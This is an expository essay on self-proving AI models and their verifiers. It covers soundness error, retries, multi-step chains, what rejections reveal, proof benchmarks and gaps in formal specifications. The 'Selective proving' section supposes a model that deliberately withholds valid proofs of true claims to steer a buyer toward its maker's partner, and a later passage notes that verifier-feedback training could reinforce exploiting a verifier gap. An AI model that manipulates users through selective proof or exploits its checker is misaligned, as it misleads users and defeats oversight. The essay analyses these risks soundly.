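Suppose a model answers 1% of questions correctly and proves every answer it gets right, and its verifier has s = 1%. On 10,000 questions, the model gets 100 right, and the verifier accepts all of them. The model gets the other 9,900 wrong, and the verifier may accept up to 1% of those, which is 99. If it accepts all 99, almost half of the 199 accepted answers are wrong, so a user who reads "s = 1%" as "99% of accepted answers are right" would be badly misled.

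The general formula follows the same steps. Let a be the model's exact accuracy and β its exact verifiability, both over the input distribution μ. The model is wrong with probability 1 − a, and the verifier then accepts with probability at most s, so an answer is both wrong and accepted with probability at most s(1 − a). The verifier accepts a share β of all answers. Therefore

Pr[ wrong, if accepted ] ≤ s(1 − a) / β.

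In the example, β is 1.99%, so the formula gives 0.01 × 0.99 / 0.0199, or 49.7%. With the same poor model and s = 2^−40, the share falls to about one in 11 billion. The table gives the largest possible share of wrong answers among accepted answers, for models that prove everything they get right.

| Model's accuracy | s = 1% | s = 2^−20 | s = 2^−40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1 in 2 | 1 in 10,600 | 1 in 11 billion |
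| 50% | 1 in 101 | 1 in a million | 1 in 1.1 trillion |
| 99% | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 104 million | 1 in 109 trillion |

The model's quality matters a lot when s = 1% but hardly matters when s = 2^−40, because a risk of one in 11 billion is far smaller than most other risks the user runs.

How sure the user can be also depends, through β, on the model's skill at proving. Suppose a model is right 90% of the time but proves only one in a thousand of its right answers, while the verifier accepts its wrong answers at the maximum rate of 1%. Out of 10,000 answers, the verifier would accept 9 right ones and 10 wrong ones, so only about 47% of the accepted answers would be right, compared with 90% of all the model's answers. The formula allows this worst case when s is as large as 1%, but it can't happen with the plain Freivalds test, which accepts every right answer.

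The share of accepted answers that are wrong is an average over μ, like accuracy. If the questions get harder and the poor model is right only once in 10,000 tries, about 99% of the accepted answers can be wrong when s = 1%. The verifier is as sound as before, but the model now gives many more wrong answers for each right one.

In the extreme case, the model always answers a particular question wrongly. If the verifier accepts an answer to that question, the answer is certainly wrong, however small s is, as long as it isn't zero. The guarantee only makes such an acceptance very unlikely.

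People make the same mistake with significance tests when they think a drug that passes at the 5% level has only a 5% chance of being useless. The 5% is the maximum chance that a useless drug passes. If a laboratory tests 1,000 useless drugs, about 50 will pass, and all 50 results are false. Zhang and colleagues likewise warn that their running measure of evidence, which a human reviewer uses to decide when to accept a claim, is not the probability that the claim is true.

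A user who can estimate beforehand how likely the answer is to be right can work out how much acceptance should change that estimate. The odds that the answer is wrong are the probability that it is wrong divided by the probability that it is right. Acceptance multiplies these odds by at most s/c, where c is the probability that the model proves the answer if it is right. Each passed Freivalds test cuts the odds at least in half, because a right product always passes and a wrong one passes at most half the time. If the user initially gives the model one chance in a thousand of being right, the odds start at 999 to 1 and are below one to a billion after 40 passed tests. Only an extremely low starting estimate would leave real doubt. A user who was certain beforehand that the model fails on this input would still be certain afterwards, and would reasonably suspect a fault in the verifier's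 software.

### From verifiability to accuracy

The bound of Amit and colleagues, an accuracy of at least β − s, counts an allowance of s for false acceptances on every input, although the verifier can falsely accept only when the model is wrong. Counting more carefully,

β ≤ a + s(1 − a).

The first term covers right answers, all of which the verifier might accept, and the second covers wrong ones. Replacing 1 − a with 1 gives back the simple bound. Solving the inequality as it stands gives a sharper one:

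a ≥ (β − s) / (1 − s).

For small s, the two bounds are almost the same. With β = 90% and s = 1%, the sharper bound gives 89.9% instead of 89%. They differ much more for a single Freivalds test, where s = 1/2. If the verifier accepts 90% of a model's products after one test each, the simple bound guarantees only 40% accuracy, while the sharper one guarantees 80%.

Freivalds' test accepts every correct product, so the accuracy also can't be higher than β. A tester can therefore conclude, apart from sampling error, that the model's accuracy is between 80% and 90% without knowing any of the correct products. With 20 tests per product instead of one, the two ends of the range are within a millionth of each other.

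The sharper bound also removes the accuracy from the formula for accepted answers. The model's error rate 1 − a is at most (1 − β)/(1 − s), so

Pr[ wrong, if accepted ] ≤ s(1 − β) / (β(1 − s)).

For the poor model, with β = 1.99% and s = 1%, this again gives 49.7%. For a model with β = 90% and the same verifier, it gives about 0.11%. Like estimating β, calculating this figure doesn't require questions with known answers, but the questions must come from the same μ as the user's.

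### Asking again until the proof passes

Asking the model again after a rejection is sensible, but every new attempt gives a wrong answer another chance to pass.

Suppose the model always errs on the user's question and the user tries k times. Each attempt passes with probability at most s, whatever happened in the earlier ones, so the probability that at least one passes is at most

1 − (1 − s)^k,

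which is never more than k × s. With s = 1% and 100 tries, the simple bound k × s is 100% and says nothing. The exact one is 63%. A verifier that sounded strict for one answer is weak for a user who keeps trying.

Retrying can also raise the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Suppose a model is always right on 90% of questions, with a proof, and always wrong on the other 10%, and its verifier accepts wrong answers at the maximum rate, s = 1%. If every user tries once, about 0.1% of accepted answers are wrong. If users try up to 100 times, the figure is 6.6%, because users with easy questions stop after one try while the others continue until a wrong answer is accepted or they reach the limit. If users keep trying until an answer is accepted, 10% of accepted answers are wrong, exactly as if there were no verifier. With s = 2^−40 and up to 100 tries, about one in 100 billion accepted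 answers is wrong.

*Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives a related law for AI agents, which are programs that call a language model repeatedly and check its work along the way. If every attempt at a question has the same chances and the user retries until one passes, the average number of attempts is 1/β, where β here is the chance that one attempt at that question passes. The accepted answer is wrong with probability b/β, where b is the chance that an attempt is both wrong and accepted. If the poor model above has a 1% chance of being right on every attempt at a question, its user needs about 50 attempts on average to get an accepted answer, which can still be wrong half the time.

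*Large Language Monkeys* (2024) reports such low chances. For each of a set of grade-school and competition mathematics problems, a model's solutions were sampled 10,000 times, and on many problems it found correct solutions only rarely. Sampling many answers to such a problem is useful only if something can pick out a right one. If one solution in 10,000 is right, a check with s = 1% may pass about 100 wrong solutions for each right one.

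*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) separates two kinds of check for this reason. With a proof checker, a user can keep generating answers until one passes, and that answer is correct. Software tests and language models that act as judges also pass some wrong answers, and more computation doesn't help to tell these apart from the right ones. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a survey of such checks, cites a language model that passed 33.6% of wrong answers on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. If that rate applied to every attempt at a problem the solver always gets wrong, at least one of five attempts would pass with probability 87%. This calculation assumes that the judge's mistakes are independent from one attempt to the next, which nothing guarantees, and the 33.6% is an average over a test set, not a bound for each question.

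A user with a proven s can plan for the retries. To keep the total chance of accepting a wrong answer below δ over k tries, it is enough to have s ≤ δ/k. With Freivalds' test this is cheap, because each extra test halves s:

- For one try and δ of one in a million, the verifier needs 20 tests.
- For 100 tries it needs 27 tests on each.
- For a million tries it needs 40.

The user doesn't have to fix the number of tries in advance. If the verifier runs 21 tests on the first attempt and adds one test on each new attempt, the chance of a false acceptance is at most 2^−21 on the first attempt, and this limit halves each time. However many attempts the user makes, the limits add up to less than 2^−20, or about one in a million.

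k has to include every attempt whose success the user would act on. If a company runs the verifier and shows customers only the attempts that passed, the hidden failures count towards k. If the customer runs the verifier with their own fresh random coins on the one answer they receive, k is 1, however many attempts the company made before.

Planning is harder if the checker has no proven s. Cho and Sun (2026), in *When Should an AI Workflow Release?*, study systems in which one program writes an answer, another scores it, and the first revises it until the score is good enough for release. They measure safety by the probability that the system releases an answer to a task it cannot solve, which corresponds to the input on which the model always errs. Their method adds up moderate evidence from several rounds instead of releasing an answer after one good score. Unlike the bound k × s, it needs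 a pool of reference cases, which it compares with the scores to turn them into evidence. As Zhang and colleagues point out, the guarantee then depends on how well those cases represent the tasks the system receives in use.

### Chains of steps

Many tasks take a sequence of steps, each using the result of the one before. If a model gets each of 100 steps right 99% of the time, and its errors are independent, it gets all 100 right with probability 0.99^100, which is 37%. To get all 100 right 99% of the time, it would need to get each step right 99.99% of the time.

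If errors at different steps aren't independent, the user can infer even less from the average accuracy about whether a whole chain is right. A model could make exactly one mistake, at a random step, in every 100-step chain. It would be right on 99% of steps but never get a whole chain right. An early mistake can also lead to later questions unlike those in the test set.

When a verifier checks every step, the guarantee holds for every input. If s = 2^−40 for each step, the chance that the verifier accepts a wrong step anywhere in a 100-step chain is at most 100 × 2^−40, or about one in 11 billion. This bound is the sum of the probabilities for each step, so it holds even if the errors are not independent.

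The model still has to prove each step in a chain. The best network that Amit and colleagues trained on greatest common divisors proved 96% of its answers. A model that proved each of 100 steps with that probability, independently, would prove all of them on the first try only 1.7% of the time. The user would usually have to stop or try again at some step, but would know which one.

A few retries solve this problem if each attempt at a step is independent of the last. With up to two tries per step, the model completes the chain 85% of the time, and with up to three, 99.4%. On average it needs about 104 attempts for the 100 steps. With three tries per step, the verifier runs at most 300 times, and the chance of accepting any wrong step stays below one in a billion. If the model instead fails every time on 4% of possible steps, retrying doesn't help, and most chains will stop at a step the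 model can't prove.

Zhao and colleagues compare this with the number of model calls needed to get a long chain right when nothing checks the steps. They construct tasks in which a wrong step leaves no later sign of the error, so the only remedy is to ask the model the same thing many times at each step and combine its answers. For n steps and a total failure probability of δ, the number of calls must grow in proportion to n × log(n/δ), so each step needs more calls as the chain gets longer. A perfect check on each step removes the log(n/δ) factor.

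If one check can cover several steps, the user can sometimes save work by checking less often and redoing the whole segment when a check fails. Suppose that a check takes as much work as a step, that each step is right 99% of the time, and that errors are independent. Checking after every step then takes about 2.02 steps' worth of work for each step completed. Checking only at the end of 100 steps takes 2.76, because the whole chain usually has to be redone. Checking after every nine or ten steps takes 1.22. Zhao and colleagues derive a formula for the best interval in their own model of such checks, and test it on GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's current flagship model, with a program that checks each segment. They correctly predicted which interval would take the least work for each amount of work per check that they tried.

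### A weak model with a strong verifier

Amit and colleagues trained one network only to output the greatest common divisor, and it was right on 99.8% of pairs. Another network, which also gave proofs, was right on 98.6% of pairs and proved 96.0% of its answers. On 1,000 pairs, a user of the first network gets about 998 right answers and 2 wrong ones and cannot tell which are wrong. A user of the second gets about 960 answers that are certainly right, because s = 0, and about 40 without a valid proof.

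The weaker model can be much weaker than this. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of answering a question correctly on each independent attempt, and proves the answer whenever it is right. Its verifier has s = 2^−40, and the user allows up to 1,000 attempts. The user gets a right answer more than 99.99% of the time, after about 100 attempts on average, and accepts a wrong one with probability below one in a billion. A model that is right 99.8% of the time but has no verifier gives a wrong answer to one question in 500, on average over μ. A user who can't check the answers but can run about 100 attempts per question is better off with the first model.

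Whether more attempts help depends on what the 1% success rate means. If the model always succeeds on 1% of questions and never on the rest, more attempts don't help, and 99 users in 100 will get no answer, though a verifier can still protect them from a wrong one.

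## What does the user learn when the proof fails?

The best greatest-common-divisor network fails to give a valid proof for about 40 of every 1,000 answers, and about 26 of those 40 are right. A rejection means that the model did not convince the verifier on this attempt, and the user usually can't tell from it whether the answer is wrong.

A failed proof doesn't show that the answer is wrong, because completeness guarantees only that some honest prover can get every correct answer accepted. The user has a trained model, which can come very close to the honest prover and still fail every time. Suppose a network always finds the right divisor, but its second coefficient is always too small by one. For 46 and 39 it answers 1 and sends −11 and 12, where −11 and 13 would have worked. The verifier computes −506 + 468 = −38 instead of 1 and rejects. It rejects on every other pair too, because lowering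 n by one lowers the sum m × a + n × b by b. This network has an accuracy of 100% and a verifiability of 0%.

Small error rates add up over a long proof. *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) compares two tasks using illustrative error rates. A model that judges the 60 steps of a correct proof, with a 0.1% chance of wrongly rejecting each one, accepts the whole proof 94% of the time. A model that fills 60 gaps in a proof, with a 1% chance of error on each, completes it correctly less than 55% of the time. Filling gaps has the higher error rate because it means writing exact formulas, variables and rule names, while judging a step only means recognising whether it is right. A self-proving model always has the harder task of writing the proof.

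### Rejections that do prove an error

The plain version of Freivalds' test accepts every right product, so a single rejection proves that the product is wrong.

The verifier for greatest common divisors can reject because the claimed divisor leaves a remainder, which means the answer is wrong, or because only the coefficients fail, in which case the answer may still be right. A user who sees only "reject" can't tell which happened. The verifier could report which test failed without extra computation, and the user would then know that an answer is wrong whenever the remainder test fails.

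### The founding experiment

Amit and colleagues trained a transformer with 6.3 million parameters, tiny for a language model, from scratch on sequences that each held two whole numbers up to 10,000 and their greatest common divisor. The self-proving versions also learned to write the two coefficients after the divisor, so the network produces its answer before the justification. The numbers came from a log-uniform distribution, in which a number is about as likely to lie between 10 and 100 as between 1,000 and 10,000. The test used 1,000 pairs from the same distribution that were not in the training data.

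The researchers compared four ways of training. The baseline network learned only to give the divisor. A second learned from accepted transcripts, and a third added reinforcement learning from the verifier's decisions. The fourth learned from annotated transcripts, which also contain the first few steps of Euclid's method. That network writes out its own intermediate steps before the coefficients, but the verifier receives only the coefficients.

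The first two columns of figures below are from the paper. The others follow from them, because this verifier has s = 0.

| Training | Accuracy | Verifiability | Right but unproved, per 1,000 | Wrong, per 1,000 | Share of rejected answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 99.8% | none | 998 | 2 | no proofs |
| Transcript learning | 98.8% | 60.3% | 385 | 12 | 97% |
| Transcript learning, then reinforcement learning | 98.9% | 78.3% | 206 | 11 | 95% |
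| Annotated transcripts | 98.6% | 96.0% | 26 | 14 | 65% |

It is unclear how much the reinforcement learning added. The paper's table implies a rise from 60.3% to 78.3%, but the text describes a rise from 40% to 79.3%, and a figure caption gives 48% as the starting value. The gain could be anywhere from 18 to 39 points. This training took four million steps and just over a month on one graphics processor. Training on annotated transcripts reached 96% in 100,000 steps, and runs of that kind took about 75 minutes each.

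The self-proving networks were about one point less accurate than the baseline. Training models to give answers that people can check can also reduce accuracy, a loss that *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) calls the "legibility tax".

Amit and colleagues tested whether the annotated network just copies out Euclid's method for as many steps as its training showed. They calculated how often the method finishes within that number of steps, which is the highest rate at which a pure copier could produce proofs. The networks exceeded this rate at every number of steps they tried.

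The number base also affected verifiability. The researchers trained networks on 68 bases and found that verifiability was a few points higher for bases with more distinct prime factors. The base doesn't affect whether a divisor is correct, so some right answers go unproved for reasons unrelated to the question.

### What a rejection is worth

If s = 0, the rejected answers make up a share 1 − β of all answers, and the right ones among them a share a − β, where a is the accuracy. Therefore

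Pr[ right, if rejected ] = (a − β) / (1 − β).

This share is 97% (38.5/39.7) for transcript learning and 65% (2.6/4.0) for annotated transcripts. The second figure is based on only about 40 rejected answers, so the true share could easily be anywhere from 50% to 80%.

The two networks are almost equally accurate, but a rejection is much stronger evidence of error for the second than for the first. With transcript learning, a rejection raises the chance that the answer is wrong from 1.2% to 3%, an increase a user could reasonably ignore. With annotated transcripts, it raises the chance from 1.4% to 35%. In general, a rejection multiplies the odds that the answer is wrong by 1/(1 − c), where c is again the probability that the model proves an answer if it is right. This factor is about 2.6 for the first network and 38 for the second. A rejection is weaker evidence of error the more often the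 model fails to prove right answers, and it is conclusive only if the model proves all of them.

To use the formula, the user needs the accuracy a as well as β, and estimating a takes questions with known answers. If a user knows only that β is 60.3% and s is zero, the accuracy could be anything from 60.3%, if every rejected answer is wrong, to 100%, if every rejected answer is right. Amit and colleagues could measure the accuracy because Euclid's method gives the right divisor for any pair. On a task where nobody can work out the right answers for a test set, a user can know exactly how often the model's proofs fail without knowing how likely a rejected answer is to be right.

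### Unfamiliar questions

Both percentages also depend on the input distribution. In the experiment's log-uniform distribution, both numbers are above 1,000 in about 6% of pairs. If a user picks numbers uniformly between 1 and 10,000, both are above 1,000 in 81% of pairs.

Suppose the annotated network's failures all fall on pairs of this kind. These are 6.25% of the pairs, and the network fails on 4% of all pairs, so it would fail on 64% of them. If it failed at the same rate on the user's large pairs, its verifiability on the user's questions would be about 48% instead of 96%. The user would still never see a wrong answer accepted, but would see many more rejections, and the figure of 65% would no longer describe those rejections. The experiment doesn't show whether the failures are concentrated like this, since the test pairs came from the training distribution.

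### Harder proofs

It is easy to find a greatest common divisor and to prove that it is correct. When proofs are harder, a model can be much better at answering than at proving its answers. *VeriContest* (Xie, Pawagi and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,006 competitive-programming problems in the language Rust and uses a tool called Verus to check whether a proof establishes that a program meets a formal statement of its task. GPT-5.5, the strongest of the ten models tested, wrote working programs for 97.51% of the problems but valid proofs for only 13.82%.

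The collection includes a proof that Verus accepts for every problem, so the failures were not due to the verifier's limits. The researchers mostly used an AI coding agent to write these proofs, and when it failed for 20 minutes, a human expert stepped in. They dropped the problem if it still had no proof after another 20 minutes, so the selection favoured provable problems. The 97.51% and the 13.82% come from separate tasks and can't go into the formula above, but a user who took a missing proof as a sign of a faulty program would throw away many good programs.

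### Merlin-Bench

Shu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework*, tested the ability to prove more broadly. Their benchmark, Merlin-Bench, takes its name from Merlin and Arthur, the traditional names for the prover and the verifier in some interactive proofs. It has 100 cases from 15 families of problems, in three tiers:

- 36 cases need a certificate. In one family, the model has to find the largest amount that can flow through a network from a source to a destination. Its certificate is a flow of that size together with a set of links that every route must cross and whose total capacity is the same, which rules out a larger flow.
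- 40 cases need several rounds of questions and replies.
- 24 cases need a proof for one of three existing checkers. These are Lean, for mathematics, Dafny, for programs, and DRAT, for showing that a set of logical conditions has no solution.

The ten models ran as agents that could write and run code. Each had 600 seconds per case, including the time to read the task and the verifier's running time. They had one attempt, and a rejection ended it.

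Over three runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol passed 62.0 cases on average and GPT-5.6 Terra passed 41.3, with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.9. The other models had one run each. Claude Opus 5 passed 59 cases and Kimi K3, the lowest, passed 22. Each score is for a model together with its agent software. DeepSeek V4 Pro passed 36 cases in DeepSeek's own agent software and 32 in OpenAI's.

Every case in the benchmark asks the model to prove a true claim, so the benchmark measures only the ability to prove. It doesn't test soundness, which Shu and colleagues derive mathematically for each protocol. Bad luck with the verifier's random choices doesn't explain the failures, because an honest prover always succeeds in five of the six families with several rounds, and in the sixth it fails with probability below one in 10 billion.

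The scores are not typical of ordinary questions, because the researchers kept a case only if Sol could finish it in time with the reference solution and at least one weaker model failed without it.

#### How a nearly honest prover fails

One of the families with several rounds concerns graphs, which are sets of points with links between some of them. The model has to prove that two graphs are different, meaning that no renaming of the points turns one into the other. The verifier secretly picks one of the graphs, renames its points at random and asks the model which graph it started from. A strong enough prover can always tell if the graphs differ, but any prover can only guess if they are the same apart from the names. The verifier sets 24 of these challenges and accepts if every reply is right, so a false claim passes with probability 2^−24, about one in 17 million.

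A model that picks the right graph 95% of the time, independently in each challenge, passes all 24 only 29% of the time. At 90%, it passes 8% of the time. But the model's replies contain far more information than the rejection does. If the graphs were the same, a model that guessed would have about a one in 670,000 chance (25 × 2^−24) of getting at least 23 of 24 right. A user who could see that the model got 23 right would therefore have strong evidence that the claim was true, even though the verifier had rejected it.

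A verifier's designers can allow for this by choosing a lower threshold in advance. One of the other protocols in Merlin-Bench has 128 parallel challenges and accepts if the model meets 64 of them. A lower threshold works for claims that the verifier tests by repeated random challenges. It doesn't help when a Bézout coefficient is wrong, because that proof has only one part that matters, which is either right or wrong.

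#### Right method, failed proof

Shu and colleagues examined one run each of two models, Sol and Terra, on the 40 multi-round cases. Sol passed 24 and Terra passed 9. In 8 of Sol's 16 failures and 7 of Terra's 31, the model had found the right method but didn't complete the proof. Separately, the researchers counted protocol faults, such as a wrongly formatted message, a lost record of the exchange or an exceeded resource limit. These occurred in 7 of Sol's failures and 18 of Terra's. The verifier can't distinguish these faults from the lack of a proof.

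Procedural advice alone, such as recording the verifier's messages and leaving time for the final submission, raised the number of cases Terra passed from 9 to 14 out of 40. With general mathematical hints, the model more often found a broadly right approach but failed to turn it into a complete proof, and the total stayed at 9. Explaining how each case was built and giving a strategy for solving it raised the total to 22.

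Access to tools also affected the results. Sol passed 12 of 18 certificate cases with tools and 2 without, and Terra passed 10 with tools and 2 without. All of the claims were true in both conditions.

### Silence as evidence

A user might still argue that a model able to prove its answer would have done so, and that a missing proof is therefore a reason to doubt the answer. Economists have studied this argument since 1981, when Grossman and Milgrom analysed sellers who can prove the quality of their goods. The seller with the best product proves it. Buyers then know that a silent seller doesn't have the best product, so the seller with the second best is better off proving it too. The same reasoning applies to each seller in turn, except the one with the worst product, who has nothing to gain from proof. Economists call this unravelling, and if it holds, buyers learn as much from a seller's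 silence as from a proof.

Unravelling happens only under certain conditions, one of which is that the seller can always prove the truth. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) recounts Dye's 1985 study of a sender who may have no evidence and can't prove that they have none. A sender with bad news can then pass for one with no news, so unravelling fails. A user with a learned prover faces the same problem. The network trained by transcript learning fails to prove 39% of its right answers, so a missing proof is common even when the answer is right.

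Unravelling can also fail when the sender can prove everything. *Withholding Verifiable Information* (Shishkin, Titova and Zhang, 2022) gives the example of a product whose quality is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. The buyer will pay for the most expensive version if its expected quality is at least 0.75, and in the simplest case the seller earns money only from that version. If the seller always proves the exact quality, the expensive version sells a quarter of the time. If the seller instead proves only that the quality is at least 0.5, whenever this is true, the expensive version sells half the time, because the average quality in that range is 0.75. A buyer whose product has a quality of 0.6 has then seen a valid proof of a true statement, but has bought something they would have turned down if they had known the exact quality. A seller whose product has a quality of 0.9 has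 no reason to prove more, because the buyer already buys.

### Selective proving

A sound verifier puts a self-proving model in a similar position to the sender in *From Design to Disclosure* (2024), who can share only the truth but need not share all of it. The model can't get a false answer accepted, except with small probability s, but it can fail to prove a true one, and the pattern of its failures can mislead a user.

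Accepted answers can mislead a user even if no one intends it. Suppose a user asks 100 yes-or-no questions, and the correct answer is yes for half of them. The model answers all of them correctly but proves 90% of the yes answers and only 30% of the no answers, because proofs that something doesn't exist tend to be harder on this task. The verifier accepts 45 yes answers and 15 no answers. All 60 are correct, but a user who judges from them alone will conclude that the answer is yes three times in four.

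A model's maker can also make proofs of true statements fail on purpose. Suppose a buyer is choosing between programs from five suppliers and asks a model to prove that each meets a formal standard. All five do, but the model sends a valid proof only for the program from its maker's business partner and faulty proofs for the other four. The buyer sees one valid proof and four failures and picks the partner's program, even though the verifier accepted nothing false.

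One such pattern isn't enough to establish manipulation. If an honest model proved right answers 60% of the time, independently, it would prove that particular program and fail on the other four about 1.5% of the time. The buyer could gain confidence by repeating the comparison, perhaps with the suppliers' names removed. A high verifiability score wouldn't rule out manipulation, just as a high accuracy score doesn't rule out a backdoor. The soundness guarantee doesn't cover this because it limits only what the verifier accepts.

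### What the user can do after a rejection

The user can first try again, which helps if the model fails only on some attempts at the question, but not if it always fails. *WybeCoder* (2026) reports a result between these two cases for programs with proofs. As the number of model calls rises, the share of problems with a program that passes its tests quickly approaches 100%, while the share with a proof rises much more slowly. If s is positive, each extra attempt also increases the chance of accepting a wrong answer.

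A later success can show whether the earlier answer was correct. If the question has only one correct output and the verifier later accepts an output different from the first, the first was wrong, apart from the chance s that the verifier accepted a wrong output. If the verifier accepts the same output with a new proof, the first answer was correct and only its proof failed.

Terra's results in Merlin-Bench suggest that better instructions may help more than repetition. But the most useful instructions there came from someone who knew how the problem was built, and a user who can't check answers is unlikely to know that.

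The user can also get the answer from one model and the proof from another. For a greatest common divisor, the user could take the answer from the more accurate baseline network and the coefficients from a self-proving one, or from the extended Euclidean algorithm, which always finds them. Models also have different strengths. In Merlin-Bench, Sol passed 24 of the 40 cases with several rounds and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 13, but on the 24 cases with existing checkers, Sol passed 14 and Claude Sonnet 5 passed 19. These totals don't show how often one model succeeds where the other fails. Using a second model from an unrelated company also makes deliberate selection harder, because both companies would have to withhold the same proof.

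For a yes-or-no question, the user can ask for a proof of the opposite claim. Shu and colleagues propose this as a future version of their benchmark. The agent would try to prove a claim in one session and its negation in another, and would score only if the verifier accepted exactly one of the proofs. For the two graphs, the opposite claim is that they are the same apart from the names, and a list matching the points of one to the points of the other proves it. If neither proof succeeds, the user knows that the question is still open. The researchers note that a benchmark could then include questions whose answers nobody knows yet. Asking for the opposite proof also lets the user get around a model that withholds proofs of unwelcome truths, provided that another prover can and will prove them.

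If none of this produces a proof, the user has to decide whether to use the unproved answer, which is no better supported than any other model output, or do without one. A rejected answer from the transcript-learning network is wrong about 3% of the time, so using it is worthwhile if a wrong answer is less than about 33 times as bad as no answer. For the annotated network, whose rejected answers are wrong 35% of the time, the limit is about three times. Per 1,000 questions, discarding every rejected answer would lose 385 right answers and avoid 12 wrong ones with the first network, and lose 26 right answers and avoid 14 wrong ones with the second.

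A user of the annotated network could also use the baseline network's answers for the 40 questions without a proof. If the baseline makes only two errors in 1,000, it gets at least 38 of those 40 right, compared with about 26 for the annotated network. Software that combines the two has to mark which answers have a proof, because otherwise the user can't tell the 960 proven answers from the 40 that are only probably right.

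## Is the claim that was proved the one the user asked about?

A verifier checks a formal claim that its author defined in advance, while the user asks a question in ordinary words. If the claim doesn't match the question, the verifier can accept an answer that is wrong for the user. The soundness error s doesn't cover this case, because it limits only how often the verifier accepts an answer that is false under the formal definition.

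### Which questions can have a verifier

A verifier needs a ground truth defined precisely enough for a program to check claims about it. This is possible for arithmetic, for a timetable that has to meet a fixed list of rules, and for a program with a formal statement of what it should do. It isn't possible for most of what people ask a chatbot, such as which of two flats to rent or whether a cover letter is too long. Some answers to these questions are better than others, but people have to judge which because nobody has a formula for it.

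The theorem about polynomial memory sets a very wide limit for precisely defined questions. It covers even problems that would take a program longer than the age of the universe to solve. In the board game Hex, for example, two players take turns placing stones, and each tries to connect two opposite sides. A program can work out who wins from a given position by trying every continuation, one at a time, and reusing its memory. With 100 empty cells, the players could fill them in about 10^158 different orders. A verifier could check a claim about the winner quickly, but nobody knows how to run the honest prover in a feasible time for every position on a large board.

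A usable verifier therefore also needs an honest prover that a real computer can run. Amit and colleagues point to two results that provide one for large classes of problems. In 2008, Shafi Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Guy Rothblum built protocols for problems that many processors working in parallel could solve very quickly. The prover runs in polynomial time, and the verifier needs little more time than it takes to read the input. In 2016, Omer Reingold, Guy Rothblum and Ron Rothblum did the same for problems that a program can solve in polynomial time with less memory than the input takes up. The number of rounds in their protocols doesn't grow with the input.

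Sometimes a trainer can get valid proofs without such a prover by working backwards. Amit and colleagues give an example from cryptography, where the input is a large prime p and the proof is the list of primes that multiply to p − 1. With this list, a verifier can quickly confirm that p is prime, but finding the list for a given p is generally hard. The trainer can instead choose the small primes first, multiply them, add 1 and test whether the result is prime. For example, 2, 3 and 7 give 43, which is prime, while 2 and 7 give 15, which isn't, so the trainer would try again. But the training examples then all come from the trainer's own method, so the model may learn patterns specific to that method and fail to prove that a number is prime when a user found it some other way.

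A precisely defined question can still leave out part of what the user wants to know. Suppose a user asks for the shortest route between two towns. The model can prove its answer by listing a distance from the start for every junction on the map. The verifier checks that the start has distance 0, that no road joins two junctions whose distances differ by more than the road's length, and that the proposed route is exactly as long as the distance listed for the destination. If all three checks pass, no route on the map is shorter. But the proof is only about the map, so the route won't be usable if a bridge on it closed this morning.

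Each verifier of this kind covers one task. The founding paper's training methods also require a separate model for each task, which Amit and colleagues list as a limitation. With a proof assistant such as Lean, one checker covers most of mathematics because the statement to be proved is part of its input. But somebody has to write a new formal statement for every question, and each one could misstate what the user asked.

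### A missing condition

The founding paper's verifier for greatest common divisors has a small gap of this kind, because the written rule doesn't require the claimed divisor y to be positive. For 212 and 159, a model can claim −53 and send the coefficients −1 and 1. The verifier accepts this because −212 + 159 = −53 and −53 divides both numbers (212 = −4 × −53 and 159 = −3 × −53), although the greatest common divisor is 53.

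For any pair, the rule accepts exactly two claims, the greatest common divisor g and its negative. The equation y = m × a + n × b makes y a multiple of g. Because y divides both a and b, it also divides g, which is a sum of multiples of a and b. The only multiples of g that divide g are g and −g. So the rule is a perfect verifier for the claim "y is the greatest common divisor, apart from its sign", but not for the paper's claim, which says that the verifier rejects every y other than the greatest common divisor. The paper's claim would hold if the rule also required y > 0.

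The gap probably did not affect the paper's experiments. The encoding puts a plus or minus sign before every number, so the networks could have output a negative answer, but all the divisors in their training examples were positive.

The check accepts the false claim −53 with probability 1, not 0, however often the user repeats it. A user who wants the largest square tile that fits a floor of 212 by 159 centimetres will notice that a tile can't be −53 centimetres wide. But a program that calculates the least common multiple by dividing 212 × 159 by the answer will get −636 instead of 636 and may continue without detecting the error.

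The gap also means that high verifiability doesn't guarantee high accuracy. A model that always answers −g and sends matching coefficients would have a measured verifiability of 100%, because the verifier accepts every answer. A tester who trusts s = 0 would conclude that the model is always right, even though every answer is wrong.

Training against the verifier can push a model towards such a gap. If a model ever output −53 with matching coefficients, Reinforcement Learning from Verifier Feedback would reinforce the mistake just as it reinforces correct answers.

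### Near misses and several right answers

Sometimes the verifier's author deliberately allows a margin of error, such as the tolerance of 1,000 in the prime-counting example. There are 78,498 primes below one million. The claim 80,000 is off by 1,502, so the verifier must reject it with probability at least 1 − s. The claim 78,900 is off by 402, so the verifier may accept or reject it. If it accepts 78,900, the user knows only that the true count lies between 77,900 and 79,900, again allowing for the chance of at most s that the verifier accepts a claim outside the tolerance.

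This margin is about 1% of the count at one million, but it is useless for small x. There are 168 primes below 1,000. A claim of 1,100 is off by 932, which is within the margin, so the verifier may accept it, although there are fewer than 1,100 whole numbers below 1,000. Margins also add up. A user could find the number of primes between 1,000,000 and 1,010,000 by asking for both counts and subtracting. The true answer is less than 1,000, but the result may be off by up to 2,000.

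The author can choose a better measure of error. If error is measured as a share of the true count and the tolerance is 1%, an accepted count can be off by at most 784 at one million and by at most 1 at one thousand. Amit and colleagues allow any measure that runs from 0 to 1, such as the share of symbols in the output that would have to change to make it correct. Under that measure, with a tolerance of 1%, an accepted number of 1,000 digits may have ten wrong digits, including the first. A measure that suits one user can therefore be wrong for another, even though both see the same accepted answer.

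High verifiability also guarantees less when there is a tolerance. A model with verifiability β gives an answer within the tolerance on at least a β − s fraction of inputs, but it might never be exactly right.

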